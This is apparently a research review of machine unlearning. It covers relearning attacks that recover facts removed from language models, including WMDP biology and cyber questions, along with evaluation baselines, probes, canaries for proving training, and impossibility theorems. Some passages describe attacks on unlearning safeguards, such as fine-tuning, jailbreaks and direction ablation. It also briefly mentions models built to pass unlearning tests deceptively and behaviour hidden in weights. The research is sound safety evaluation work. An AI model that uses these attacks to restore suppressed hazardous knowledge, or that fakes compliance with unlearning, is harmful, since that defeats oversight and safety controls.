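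They also checked whether the attack can find knowledge that is certainly present. They taught a model randomly generated birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. Then they froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and the relearning test brought it back to 83%.

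### Birthdays taught by fine-tuning

The fourth collection in the main experiment also consisted of random birthdays. These could not have been in Llama 3's pretraining data, so Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned the model on them, this time without freezing any layers. An early version of the paper reported that the attack recovered these facts too. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment.

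In the corrected results, the recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. The original model cannot score above 100%, so the models unlearned with the last two methods also scored below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same attack, and the margin of error is up to 5.5 points. The attack therefore could not distinguish these two unlearned models from one that never learned the birthdays.

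Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. They tested only one collection of this kind, so this explanation is a guess. Their experiment with frozen layers suggests that the location of the changes matters too. The attack recovered knowledge when gradient difference could not alter the layers that held the birthdays, but recovered none when gradient difference could alter the whole model. However, other settings also differed between the two experiments.

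The correction affects how to read results on TOFU, a popular benchmark that also teaches a model made-up facts, in this case about fictitious authors, and then measures how well the model forgets them. A method may pass such a test and still fail to remove facts learned in pretraining.

### When an attack supplies the answer

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further training consistently weakens unlearning. However, many of these experiments train on part of the forget set or on closely related text, which may teach the answers again. For example, *BLADE* (2026) tests its new unlearning method by fine-tuning for one epoch on the forget set itself. The unlearning weakened in that test, but a model that had never been trained on the facts would also have learned something from the same data.

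Even separate facts can share clues, so training a model on some can help it guess others. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU existed. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although it could not have held any facts about these authors before fine-tuning. An attacker who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that the model had kept the facts.

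Prompts can also carry information. One attack that Feng and colleagues examine uses a computer search to find a string of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that improves the model's answers when placed before each question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry about 1,500 bits. Specifying the right answers to 55% of the roughly 1,300 biology questions in WMDP takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain all the answers the attack seems to recover.

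Feng and colleagues showed that a string can pick up information from the model it is optimised on. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions and optimised a string on that copy. Placing the string before the questions raised the original Llama model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The published attack could leak answers in a similar way, because it compares the unlearned model's internal activity with that of the model before unlearning, which still holds the answers.

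Some recoveries are too large to explain in this way. Jakub Łucki and colleagues, whose result Feng and colleagues cite, used RMU to unlearn the WMDP biology questions, which lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Five examples could teach a model how to respond to the questions, but they could hardly teach it the answers to hundreds of them.

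### Newer methods under the relearning test

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied Deeb and Roger's test to a later Llama model of the same size. They trained the model on four-fifths of each collection, using 100 epochs for the WMDP questions and 30 for the dated events. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that the model gave to the right answer before and after the attack. Guessing would give 25.

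| Method | WMDP cyber | WMDP biology | Dated events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 → 57.0 | 29.0 → 69.0 | 46.1 → 64.0 |
| Negative preference optimization | 23.9 → 57.1 | 25.9 → 66.7 | 27.9 → 63.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
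| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

MLP Breaking changes the outputs of certain layers until they no longer point in the same direction as before. Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang introduced CIR in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025). It removes from each unlearning update the patterns that harmful and harmless text share. SAM searches for weights that keep working when an attacker changes them slightly. Xiao and colleagues added their own method, minor component unlearning (MCU).

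The older methods fail almost completely, as they did in 2024. The best combinations leave the attacker only a few points above guessing and hardly affect the model's general knowledge. With MCU, the model's MMLU score fell from 65.1 to between 63.8 and 64.7. Xiao and colleagues also tested MCU on two models from other developers, where the attack raised scores by at most 7.4 points.

These results rest on few questions. The WMDP collections contained 203 cyber and 144 biology questions, so the held-out fifths had about 41 and 29. One more correct answer changes the score by about 2.4 points on cyber and 3.4 on biology. SAM did better than MCU on the cyber questions by 3.1 points, which is little more than one answer.

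Random guessing may also be the wrong baseline. Sondej and Yang found that on the WMDP cyber questions where their attack improved the model's answer, the right option was the longest of the four 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other questions. The attack may have taught the model to prefer long options. A model that had never learned the facts might also score above 25% after the attack, and models unlearned with the best methods might already match that score. Deeb and Roger had such a baseline for the birthdays they tested, but producing one for facts from pretraining would require pretraining a model without those facts.

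Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between methods by looking at the model's internal activity on forget-set text. Most of the variation lies along a few directions that many texts share. The older methods mostly change the model along these dominant directions, and the attack often reverses more than 90% of that change. MCU removes the dominant directions from the calculation, so that unlearning acts on the minor ones. In a simplified model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive that the share of a change reversed after $t$ steps is about

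$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,t),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$ and $c$ is a constant. Suppose an attack reverses 90% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only about 2%, but an attack lasting 100 times as long would reverse 90% there too. If that were the whole explanation, the knowledge would still be in the model and the attacker would just need more computing power.

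The paper also argues that minor directions mostly encode details of individual texts, so training on other texts does not push them consistently and cannot restore them. If so, the attacker's data does not contain what is missing, and the facts may really have been removed. Extending the attack would help decide between the two explanations.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) includes an experiment of this kind with another method, JensUn. The researchers made a model unlearn facts on five topics, retrained it on two, and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The score rose slowly and then nearly levelled off, but the trend is uncertain with so few correct answers. In the same paper, the score for a rival method that uses SAM rose back to 58% after retraining.

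Another method, in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), kept accuracy below 40% through five epochs of training on similar but distinct data. Guessing gave about 35%, and most of the other methods reached about 50%.

### Evidence from internal representations

An inspector with the weights can examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) found that simple linear calculations could still extract information about forgotten data from language models' internal activity after unlearning. The more of this information the original and unlearned models shared, the more vulnerable the unlearned model tended to be to known reconstruction attacks.

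Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, studied image classifiers, where the two stages are easier to separate. Most of the network turns an image into a list of features, and a final layer turns the features into a class label. Gao and colleagues unlearned whole classes of images, froze the features, and trained a new final layer on labelled images of all the classes. This new layer, called a linear probe, shows how well the features still separate the forgotten classes from the others.

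The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes. Before the probe, every unlearned model in the table recognised at most about 5% of the images from those classes.

| Model | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Retrained without the classes | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |
| Gradient ascent plus retain-set training | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |
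| Training on random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.9% |

SCRUB trains the model to depart from its original predictions on the forget set while keeping them elsewhere.

Gao and colleagues conclude that current methods often fail to remove information from the features. Their results from retrained models support this only in part. On CIFAR-100, the probe recognised the forgotten class more often in a model retrained without it than in any of the unlearned models. Features learned from the other 99 classes were evidently good enough to separate the forgotten one, once the probe had labelled examples. A high probe score therefore doesn't prove retention. The Tiny-ImageNet results are stronger evidence, because the unlearned models scored almost twice as high as the retrained one.

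Hsu and colleagues found that some unlearned models still recognised slightly altered images that a retrained model did not. They changed each image by only about 0.03 in norm, too little for a person to notice. This finding also depends on the baseline, because two models retrained with different random choices may disagree about such images too. The 7% they found on CIFAR-10 is therefore evidence of a trace only as far as it exceeds the disagreement between retrained models. Their proof that disagreement is inevitable assumes that the unlearned and retrained models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, but two accurate models might agree far more often.

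A model's outputs can fail to show what information remains inside it. Gao and colleagues showed that changing only a model's final layer can bring its accuracy on a class it is meant to forget close to zero. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes deceptive models whose outputs passed tests for unlearning about 97% of the time, while their internal representations stayed the same.

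### What a failed attack leaves open

If an attack recovers facts that it did not supply, and works much better on the unlearned model than on the baseline model, that unlearned model must have contained them. A failed attack doesn't show that the facts are gone, because a different attack might have succeeded. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues has the same limitation.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) gives an extreme example. Before unlearning, the language model Yi-6B scored 78.9% accuracy on the forget set. After unlearning it with gradient ascent, the researchers tried adversarial prompts, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), worked examples in the prompt, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03%. Further training then raised it to 78.2%. The data used in that training may have supplied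 some of the facts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model had kept. But if it had kept most of them, the first four attacks failed to detect this.

Feng and colleagues argue that fine-tuning sets an upper limit on what other attacks can achieve, because it changes the weights directly. That is a good reason to include it in any test, but a particular fine-tuning run can still fail to recover knowledge that remains in the model. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, and recovered the knowledge after trying many learning rates and training lengths. An attacker who tried only a few of those settings might have reported that the knowledge was gone.

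Deeb and Roger also note that their attack could fail if a model suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, because lifting the suppression from some facts might not restore the others. Cryptographic constructions can also hide behaviour in a model so that no efficient inspection of its weights will reveal it. A good result on the relearning test therefore supports a claim about specified attackers, such as those with the weights, 628 related facts and six epochs of training, but doesn't show that the mutual information is zero.

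### Why membership inference cannot prove training

Data owners often want to show that a company trained on their work, or kept using it after promising to unlearn it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that membership inference cannot give convincing evidence of this for large commercial models, even though a model usually has a lower loss on examples from its training data.

The false positive rate, the chance of a positive result for a company that had not used the data, is hard to estimate. The data's owner needs to know how models trained without the data behave on it. Researchers who experiment with small models can find out by training hundreds of them. An outsider has only the company's finished model, usually doesn't know what else was in the training data, and cannot afford to train another model.

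Testing the finished model on other data is not a substitute. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain article would have a loss of 0 on it, while every such model would have a loss of 1 on other unseen articles. If the article's owner treated a loss below 0.5 as proof of training, the owner would have a 50% chance of wrongly accusing a company that had not used the article. Yet the owner would find no errors when checking the test on the other articles.

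In practice, the comparison data also tends to differ from the disputed data. If an owner uses articles published after the model's training ended, the test may be detecting newer topics and dates. Unpublished drafts avoid this problem, but people quote and discuss published articles, so a model might learn an article's content from them without being trained on the article itself.

A planted canary solves the problem by making the data random in a known way. Suppose a newspaper adds a randomly chosen nine-digit number to an article before publishing it. Later, it measures the model's loss on that number and on the other possible numbers, and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the training did not depend on the choice, every number had the same chance of being chosen, whatever the model's peculiarities. With $N$ possible numbers, the chance that the real one ranks among the first $k$ is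 therefore at most

$$\frac{k}{N}.$$

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so the chance of ranking in the first thousand is at most one in a million. Calculating this doesn't require training another model. The newspaper can estimate the rank from a random sample instead of testing all billion numbers.

Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept watermarks, which are random patterns that an owner hides in the data, and extraction, in which the model reproduces a long passage. A model would have a negligible chance of producing several paragraphs of an article word for word if it had never been trained on them.

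A company could not easily explain away a canary by forging a log. It might find other data that would have produced the same weights, but it would have to choose that data to imitate the effect of the newspaper's number. The chance of $k/N$ would then not apply, because it assumes training that did not depend on the number.

If a canary still ranks near the top after a deletion request, the final weights still carry a trace of it. The company may have left the article in the training data, its unlearning method may have failed, or the retain set may contain a copy of the article from another website. An ordinary rank is much weaker evidence that the article was unlearned, because the model may never have memorised the canary, or may have lost it while keeping the rest of the article.

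## The case that post-hoc unlearning fails by its nature

Relearning attacks brought back most of the facts that gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and RMU had targeted in language models. Some researchers conclude that these methods share a flaw that a better loss function would not repair. The claims they make differ in strength:

- No current method removes knowledge from a language model.
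- No method that sees only the trained model and the forget set can do so.
- No gradient-based method applied after training can do so, whatever its objective. This is the inherency claim.

### What researchers have claimed in print

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* comes closest to arguing that post-hoc unlearning fails by its nature. It attributes the failures to "a structural property of the optimization approach" rather than to any particular method. According to the survey, training spreads a fact across many weights in a way that depends on everything the model learned before, so gradient ascent changes the weights differently instead of reversing the training. This changes the model's outputs but may leave the stored fact intact. The same weights also support unrelated abilities, so stronger gradient ascent damages the model.

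These reasons explain why ascent does not restore an earlier state of the model, but they don't show that the fact survives. Ascent may still lead to different weights that no longer encode it. The survey's criticism applies to updates that change outputs "without altering internal representations", and not all gradient updates are like that. RMU, for instance, computes its gradients from the model's internal activity. According to the survey, future methods might find where a model stores a fact and then remove it with gradient updates. Its conclusion covers only the vast majority of current methods, so the survey as a whole supports the first claim on the list.

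In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) make the more cautious claim that models are not organised in a way that makes a capability easy to extract afterwards, and that removing one is "extremely hard". They filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights, and found that this was ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. This is a reason to prefer filtering in practice, but a comparison with one unlearning method cannot show that all such methods must fail.

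Other papers make claims only about existing methods. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) calls the forgetting these methods produce an illusion, though its subtitle promises a fix. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that keeps one chosen domain and forgets everything else, but concedes that the method suppresses harmful abilities instead of erasing them. Further training on 400 ordinary instruction examples raised the success rate of attacks to about 40%.

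The evidence for this weakest claim is good. The cyber-defence survey describes an attack by Łucki and colleagues that removes certain directions from an unlearned model's internal activity without changing its weights. The attack restored accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to its level before unlearning. Łucki and colleagues also found that between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights accounted for the whole effect of unlearning, and that deleting those weights raised scores on hazardous knowledge by at least ten points for every method tested. If so few weights produce the effect, the rest presumably still hold the knowledge.

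### Why the order of training matters

The closest result to a proof that post-hoc unlearning fails by its nature concerns retrain equivalence, the requirement that an unlearned model make the same predictions as a model retrained on the retain set alone. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set. Local unlearning is attractive for large models because its running time does not grow with the rest of the training data.

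Developers train language models in stages, such as pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training. Two models that go through the same stages in different orders end up with different weights. Yu and colleagues ask whether the same local unlearning method, applied without knowledge of the order, can make both models match a single retrained model.

They study linear regression with more weights than examples. Each stage fits its own dataset $(X, y)$ but pays a penalty for moving away from the weights $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ that the previous stage left:

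$$\lVert X\theta - y\rVert^2 + \mu\lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2 .$$

This is a form of ridge regression, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a single weight, one example per stage, an input of 1 and $\mu = 1$, the best weight is the average of the previous weight and the new label. Suppose stage A has the label 1, stage B has the label 0, and the weight starts at 0. Training on A takes the weight to 0.5, and then training on B takes it to 0.25. In the opposite order, training on B leaves the weight at 0, and then training on A takes it to 0.5.

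Now the developer runs gradient ascent on a forget set of $k$ examples with inputs $X_U$ and labels $y_U$. With step size $\eta$, each step is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}\big(X_U\theta_{t-1} - y_U\big).$$

Both models receive the same forget set, so the term with $y_U$ cancels when one update is subtracted from the other. Writing $\Delta\theta_t$ for the difference between the two models' weights and $M$ for $\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}X_U$, this leaves

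$$\Delta\theta_t = (I+M)^t\,\Delta\theta_0 .$$

Each step multiplies the difference by $I+M$. In directions that the forget-set inputs span, $M$ is positive, so the difference grows by a constant factor each step. In all other directions, $M$ is zero, so the difference doesn't change.

In the one-weight example, let the forget set be stage A and choose the step size so that $M = 0.1$. A model retrained on B alone would have a weight of 0.

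| Ascent steps | Trained on A, then B | Trained on B, then A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 7 | −0.46 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 50 | −87.0 | −57.7 | 29.3 |

One model comes close to the retrained weight after three steps and the other after seven, so no single number of steps works for both.

For the general case, let $d_t$ be the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on $m$ test inputs. The theorem gives, for every $t$ beyond some starting point,

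$$d_t \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_U^2\,\lVert P_U\Delta\theta_0\rVert^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho)^{2t}.$$

Here $P_U\Delta\theta_0$ is the part of the initial difference that lies in the forget-set directions, and $\sigma_U$ measures how strongly the test inputs respond to those directions. The growth rate $\rho$ averages the rates in the different directions, weighted by how much of the initial difference lies in each. Yu and colleagues prove that, for data from continuous distributions and a large enough test set, all these quantities are nonzero with probability one. The starting point is late enough for the growing part of the difference to outweigh the constant part.

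With $\rho = 0.1$ and $t = 50$, the factor $(1+\rho)^{2t}$ is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. The squared difference grows by this factor, so the predictions themselves end up about 117 times as far apart. If two models are both within a tolerance ε of the same retrained model on this squared measure, they are within 4ε of each other. So once $d_t$ exceeds 4ε, at least one of them must be more than ε from the retrained model.

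Yu and colleagues call the result an impossibility triangle. An unlearning method for models trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: using only forget-set gradients, working without knowledge of the training history, and achieving retrain equivalence. In a web summary, their institute, Princeton Language and Intelligence, describes unlearning as "path-dependent by nature" and local methods as "doomed to fail" when nobody knows the order of the stages. This is the second claim on the list, with retrain equivalence in place of removal.

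### Four orders of fine-tuning

Language models are not linear, so Yu and colleagues tested the prediction on five of them, three from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, with between 1 and 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets, one after another: general instructions, TOFU's fictitious authors, school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set. They came first, second, third or last, while the other three datasets stayed in the same order.

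They then ran one epoch of unlearning with gradient ascent, negative preference optimization or SimNPO, a variant that does without the original model as a reference. The forget score is the fall in the average log-probability of the standard refusal and 20 rephrasings of it. These are the scores for gradient ascent:

| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.18 |
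| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.12 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.86 |

For the smallest Llama model, assuming natural logarithms, a score of 7.9 means the typical refusal became about 2,700 times less likely, and a score of 0.18 means it became only 1.2 times less likely. The developer ran the same algorithm on the same data in both cases.

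Yu and colleagues call the slow forgetting of recently learned data the recency effect. They count one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their published scores contain two, both for SimNPO on Qwen models. The one-weight example behaves similarly. The model that learned A last needed seven steps to forget it, while the other needed three, because the model that has just learned A fits it better and so has a smaller gradient on it. A better fit cannot fully explain the effect in language models, because versions of the two smaller Llama models that made nearly identical predictions before unlearning still diverged during it.

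The side effects also varied with the order. Under gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 12 to 36 percentage points for Llama 2 13B and from −23 to +6 for Qwen2.5 14B. These two models were too expensive to train repeatedly, so some of the spread may be chance. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four random seeds on the smallest Qwen model. The results agreed closely across seeds for the first few steps, then increasingly diverged. The dependence on order persisted under other learning rates and schedules.

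In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether unlearning one phrasing of an answer also lowers the probability of a paraphrase. They wrote 40 unsafe requests, each with a refusal and two differently worded openings to a compliant answer. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the three sets of answers in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the compliant wordings. In the two orders where the model had learned that wording first, both compliant wordings fell in probability until they were less likely than the refusal. In the other four orders, only the targeted wording became less likely.

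Yu and colleagues call the narrower result superficial forgetting and the broader one deep forgetting. Deep forgetting is clearly better for safety, but it may be worse by the standard of retrain equivalence. The alternative wording was in the retain set, so a model retrained without the targeted wording would still have learned to comply using the alternative wording.

### What the theorem leaves out

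The proof gives both models the same number of ascent steps, and its bound applies only after enough steps. By step 50 in the one-weight example, both models are too far from the retrained weight to be useful. Developers stop long before that, and they could also use the loss on the forget set to decide when to stop. In the example, a developer who knew that the retrained model's loss on A was 1 could stop each model at about the right step. With many weights, this would not be enough, because ascent cannot correct differences outside the forget-set directions.

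The proof of exponential growth applies to gradient ascent on a squared loss. It does not carry over to negative preference optimization, whose gradient weakens as the forget set becomes less likely, so the evidence about that method comes from the experiments.

There may also be more than one retrained model to match, because the theorem does not require the forget set to be a whole stage. If data from both stages remain after the deletion, retraining on them in a different order gives a different model, so a fair test would compare each unlearned model with the one retrained in the same order. The theorem's result still holds after enough unlearning steps, because the gap between the two retrained models is fixed while the gap between the unlearned ones keeps growing, but it may not hold when developers take few steps. The experiment with four stages avoids this problem because removing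 the refusals always leaves the same three stages in the same order. However, Yu and colleagues did not set out to measure which model ended closest to a retrained one.

They also exclude methods that use retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during training, and certified methods. The first exclusion matters most for the claim that post-hoc unlearning fails by its nature, because gradient difference and RMU both train on retained data. The theorem therefore does not cover two of the methods whose poor results under relearning attacks made the claim plausible.

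### Any method that sees only the forget set

In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) give a more general impossibility result that does not depend on gradients. They consider any algorithm that receives only the trained model and the forget set.

Suppose a learning program takes numbers labelled positive and outputs the smallest. One dataset has positive examples at 3 and 5, and another has them at 3 and 9. Both produce the model "3". Retraining without the 3 gives 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. An unlearning algorithm that receives only the model "3" and the request to delete 3 gets the same input in both cases, so its output must have the same distribution in both.

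Radić and colleagues derive from this a lower bound on a version of the ε used in certified unlearning. If $N$ datasets give the same model but have widely separated retrained models, the unlearning algorithm has the same output distribution for all $N$. It therefore produces at least one of the retrained models with probability at most $1/N$, although retraining would produce that model almost every time. If the algorithm also barely changes a model when there is nothing to delete, ε must be at least about $\ln N$, which is 4.6 for a hundred datasets. For one standard classifier, the hard-margin support vector machine, the retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart, so with noise of a fixed size, no finite ε holds for every dataset and deletion request.

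This result comes closer to establishing the second claim on the list than the theorem about training order does, but it concerns only guarantees that must hold for all datasets. It would not apply to a learner that stored its whole dataset in the model, since the unlearning algorithm could read out the retained data and retrain. Radić and colleagues say that their bounds do not rule out forget-only unlearning in particular cases, and they attribute existing successes partly to definitions of unlearning that are weaker than matching retraining.

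They also calculate how much information about its training data a model must store for forget-only unlearning to work. For learners like the one above, ordinary training stores $\log_2(N/n)$ bits about the dataset, where $N$ is now the number of possible positions and $n$ is the number of examples. Handling requests to delete up to $m$ examples requires about $m$ times as many bits. With $N/n = 1{,}024$ and $m = 100$, that is about 1,000 bits instead of 10.

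Unlearning fails to match retraining here because the model has kept too little information about its training data, which is the reverse of the reason behind the inherency claim. An example is ridge regression on examples from a single category, with labels of +1 or −1 and a penalty of 1. The fitted weight is the sum of the labels divided by one more than their number. The weight is 0 for a dataset with one example of each label and for a dataset with two of each. Deleting a +1 should change it to −1/2 in the first case and to −1/4 in the second. Radić and colleagues construct a family of datasets whose fitted weights are all zero. Those weights carry no information about which of the datasets the developer used, so there is no stored knowledge to recover.

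### Missing the retrained model without keeping the data

Gradient ascent can also remove information completely and still miss the retrained model. In the one-weight example, suppose that stage B has the label 0.6 and that the developer trains on A and then B. If A's label is 1, training ends at 0.55. One ascent step on A with $M = 1/3$ gives

$$0.55 + \tfrac13(0.55 - 1) = 0.40 .$$

If A's label had been 5, training would have ended at a weight of 1.55, and the same step would still have given 0.40. The step gives 0.40 whatever A's label was, so nothing about the label can be inferred from the final weight. The method therefore achieves removal, but not retrain equivalence, because a model retrained on B alone would have a weight of 0.30.

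This refutes the claim that post-hoc unlearning fails by its nature in all models, though a model with one weight is no evidence of what is practical in a language model. It also confirms how much the training history matters. For a model trained on B and then A, the step that erases the label requires $M = 1$, and a developer who does not know the order cannot tell which value of $M$ to use. Too much ascent makes the weight depend on the label again. In the earlier table, 50 steps took the weight to −87 with a label of 1. They would have taken it to −435 with a label of 5, so anyone who knew the procedure could work out the label from the weight.

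Retrain equivalence can also require more than removing particular facts. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, give the example of a model that gains general mathematical ability by training on certain problems. A model retrained without those problems would lack that ability, so an unlearned model that keeps it is not equivalent to the retrained one, even if none of the problems can be recovered from it.

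### Matching the retrained model without removing the knowledge

The opposite can also happen, and this is the best experimental argument that post-hoc unlearning fails by its nature. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) gave unlearning the most favourable objective they could think of. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text, and a second, the "oracle", on the English text alone. They then trained the first model to reproduce the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

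When Lee and colleagues then trained both on Korean text, the first model relearned the language much faster than the oracle. Both received the same amount of Korean text, so the difference must come from what the first model had kept. The same happened with models that had learned multiplication and division alongside addition and subtraction. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the oracle, relearned about as slowly as the oracle.

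The experiment suggests that training on outputs stops changing the weights once the outputs match, because the loss is then close to zero. Nothing in that loss acts on knowledge that no longer affects the outputs. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* uses information theory to make a related argument. It divides a model into a backbone, which computes internal representations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Changing the decoder can make a fact almost invisible in the output, but it doesn't change the amount of information in the representations, which depends only on the backbone.

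Methods that use retained data have a similar problem. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) analyses objectives that combine training on the retain set with an adjustable amount of ascent on the forget set, and shows that they recover retraining only when the amount of ascent is zero. Ascent can do harm because the two sets resemble each other. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) shows for logistic regression that alternating descent and ascent can leave the model further from the retrained model than it was at the start.

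Without gradient ascent, a developer is left with ordinary training on the retain set. This has the right target but may never reach it, because the original model already fits the retained data and the gradients are small. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) gives an example from image retrieval. Its method trains the core of a model without the forget set from the start and confines that data to a separate part. The researchers also tried four ways of adding this separation to a finished model, and all four versions still held the forget set after 30 epochs. They write that withholding new gradients "cannot remove what the weights already carry".

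These results support only the narrower claim that unlearning tends to leave knowledge behind when its objective scores only outputs and it starts from intact weights. Changing either condition changes the result. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) finds that common methods leave the stored knowledge in place and create neurons that counteract it. The paper adds a penalty that discourages such neurons, and reports that the knowledge then does not return under two kinds of retraining. The penalty changes the objective, which should not help if post-hoc unlearning fails by its nature, though surviving two attacks does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

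Lee and colleagues change the starting weights. They first suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, which gives weights $\theta_s$. Then they damage a copy of the model by shrinking its weights and mixing in random noise $N$:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_s + \alpha\beta N .$$

The final step trains the damaged copy to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model survives, and $\beta$ scales the noise. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining required and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

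Whether this counts against the inherency claim depends on what "gradient-based" covers. The developer starts from a finished model and uses gradients in both training phases, but much of the removal comes from damaging the weights between those phases. Noise plays a similar role in the certified method of Koloskova and colleagues. Someone could save the claim by restricting it to gradient steps from undamaged weights, but it would then no longer apply to everything a developer can do after training.

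*DETER* (2026) also suggests that the problem lies in the starting weights. It filtered out documents about the unwanted subject and also used simple gradient ascent during pretraining. By its measure, the resulting models were more than twice as resistant to later fine-tuning on that subject as models with filtering alone or with RMU applied afterwards. Gradient ascent therefore worked well when there was little knowledge to remove, but this does not show that it could have removed much.

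Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment seems to be a counterexample even to the restricted claim. In it, gradient difference on undamaged weights withstood the relearning attack, but only for facts taught by fine-tuning.

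## Whether unverifiable removal means failed removal

Even if nobody can show from a model's weights that the forget set is gone, post-hoc methods may still have removed it. Concluding that they never do assumes that successful removal would leave a mark in the weights that an inspector could find. The forging theorem supports the inherency claim only under that assumption.

### The same test applied to retraining

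Removal can succeed even when the final weights cannot confirm it. Suppose a company discards its old model and trains a new one without a withdrawn record. In the one-weight model, training on batch B, which omits the record, takes the weight from 1 to 0.8. Batch A, which contains the withdrawn example (1, 0), would have produced the same change. An inspector who receives the weight 0.8 therefore cannot rule out that the company used A.

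Thudi and colleagues accept this consequence. They add that even a log of the retraining would not prove that it took place, because a company that never retrained could forge one.

The withdrawn record had no influence on a model honestly retrained without it. If removal failed whenever it could not be certified, retraining would fail too, so the theorem is not an objection to post-hoc methods in particular.

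Retraining excludes the data by construction, whereas gradient ascent needs a separate argument to show that it removes anything, so the burden of proof is on people who use gradient ascent. A defender of the inherency claim might cite this difference, but it comes from what each procedure does and doesn't depend on the forging theorem. Certified methods such as noisy fine-tuning start from a finished model, as gradient ascent does, and their proofs provide the separate argument.

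### A definition that an untouched model meets

Taken literally, the reachability definition means unlearning requires no work when a forgery exists, because the unchanged model already meets the definition. Arguing that erasing data is difficult requires a definition that the unchanged model fails, and the forging theorem does not provide one.

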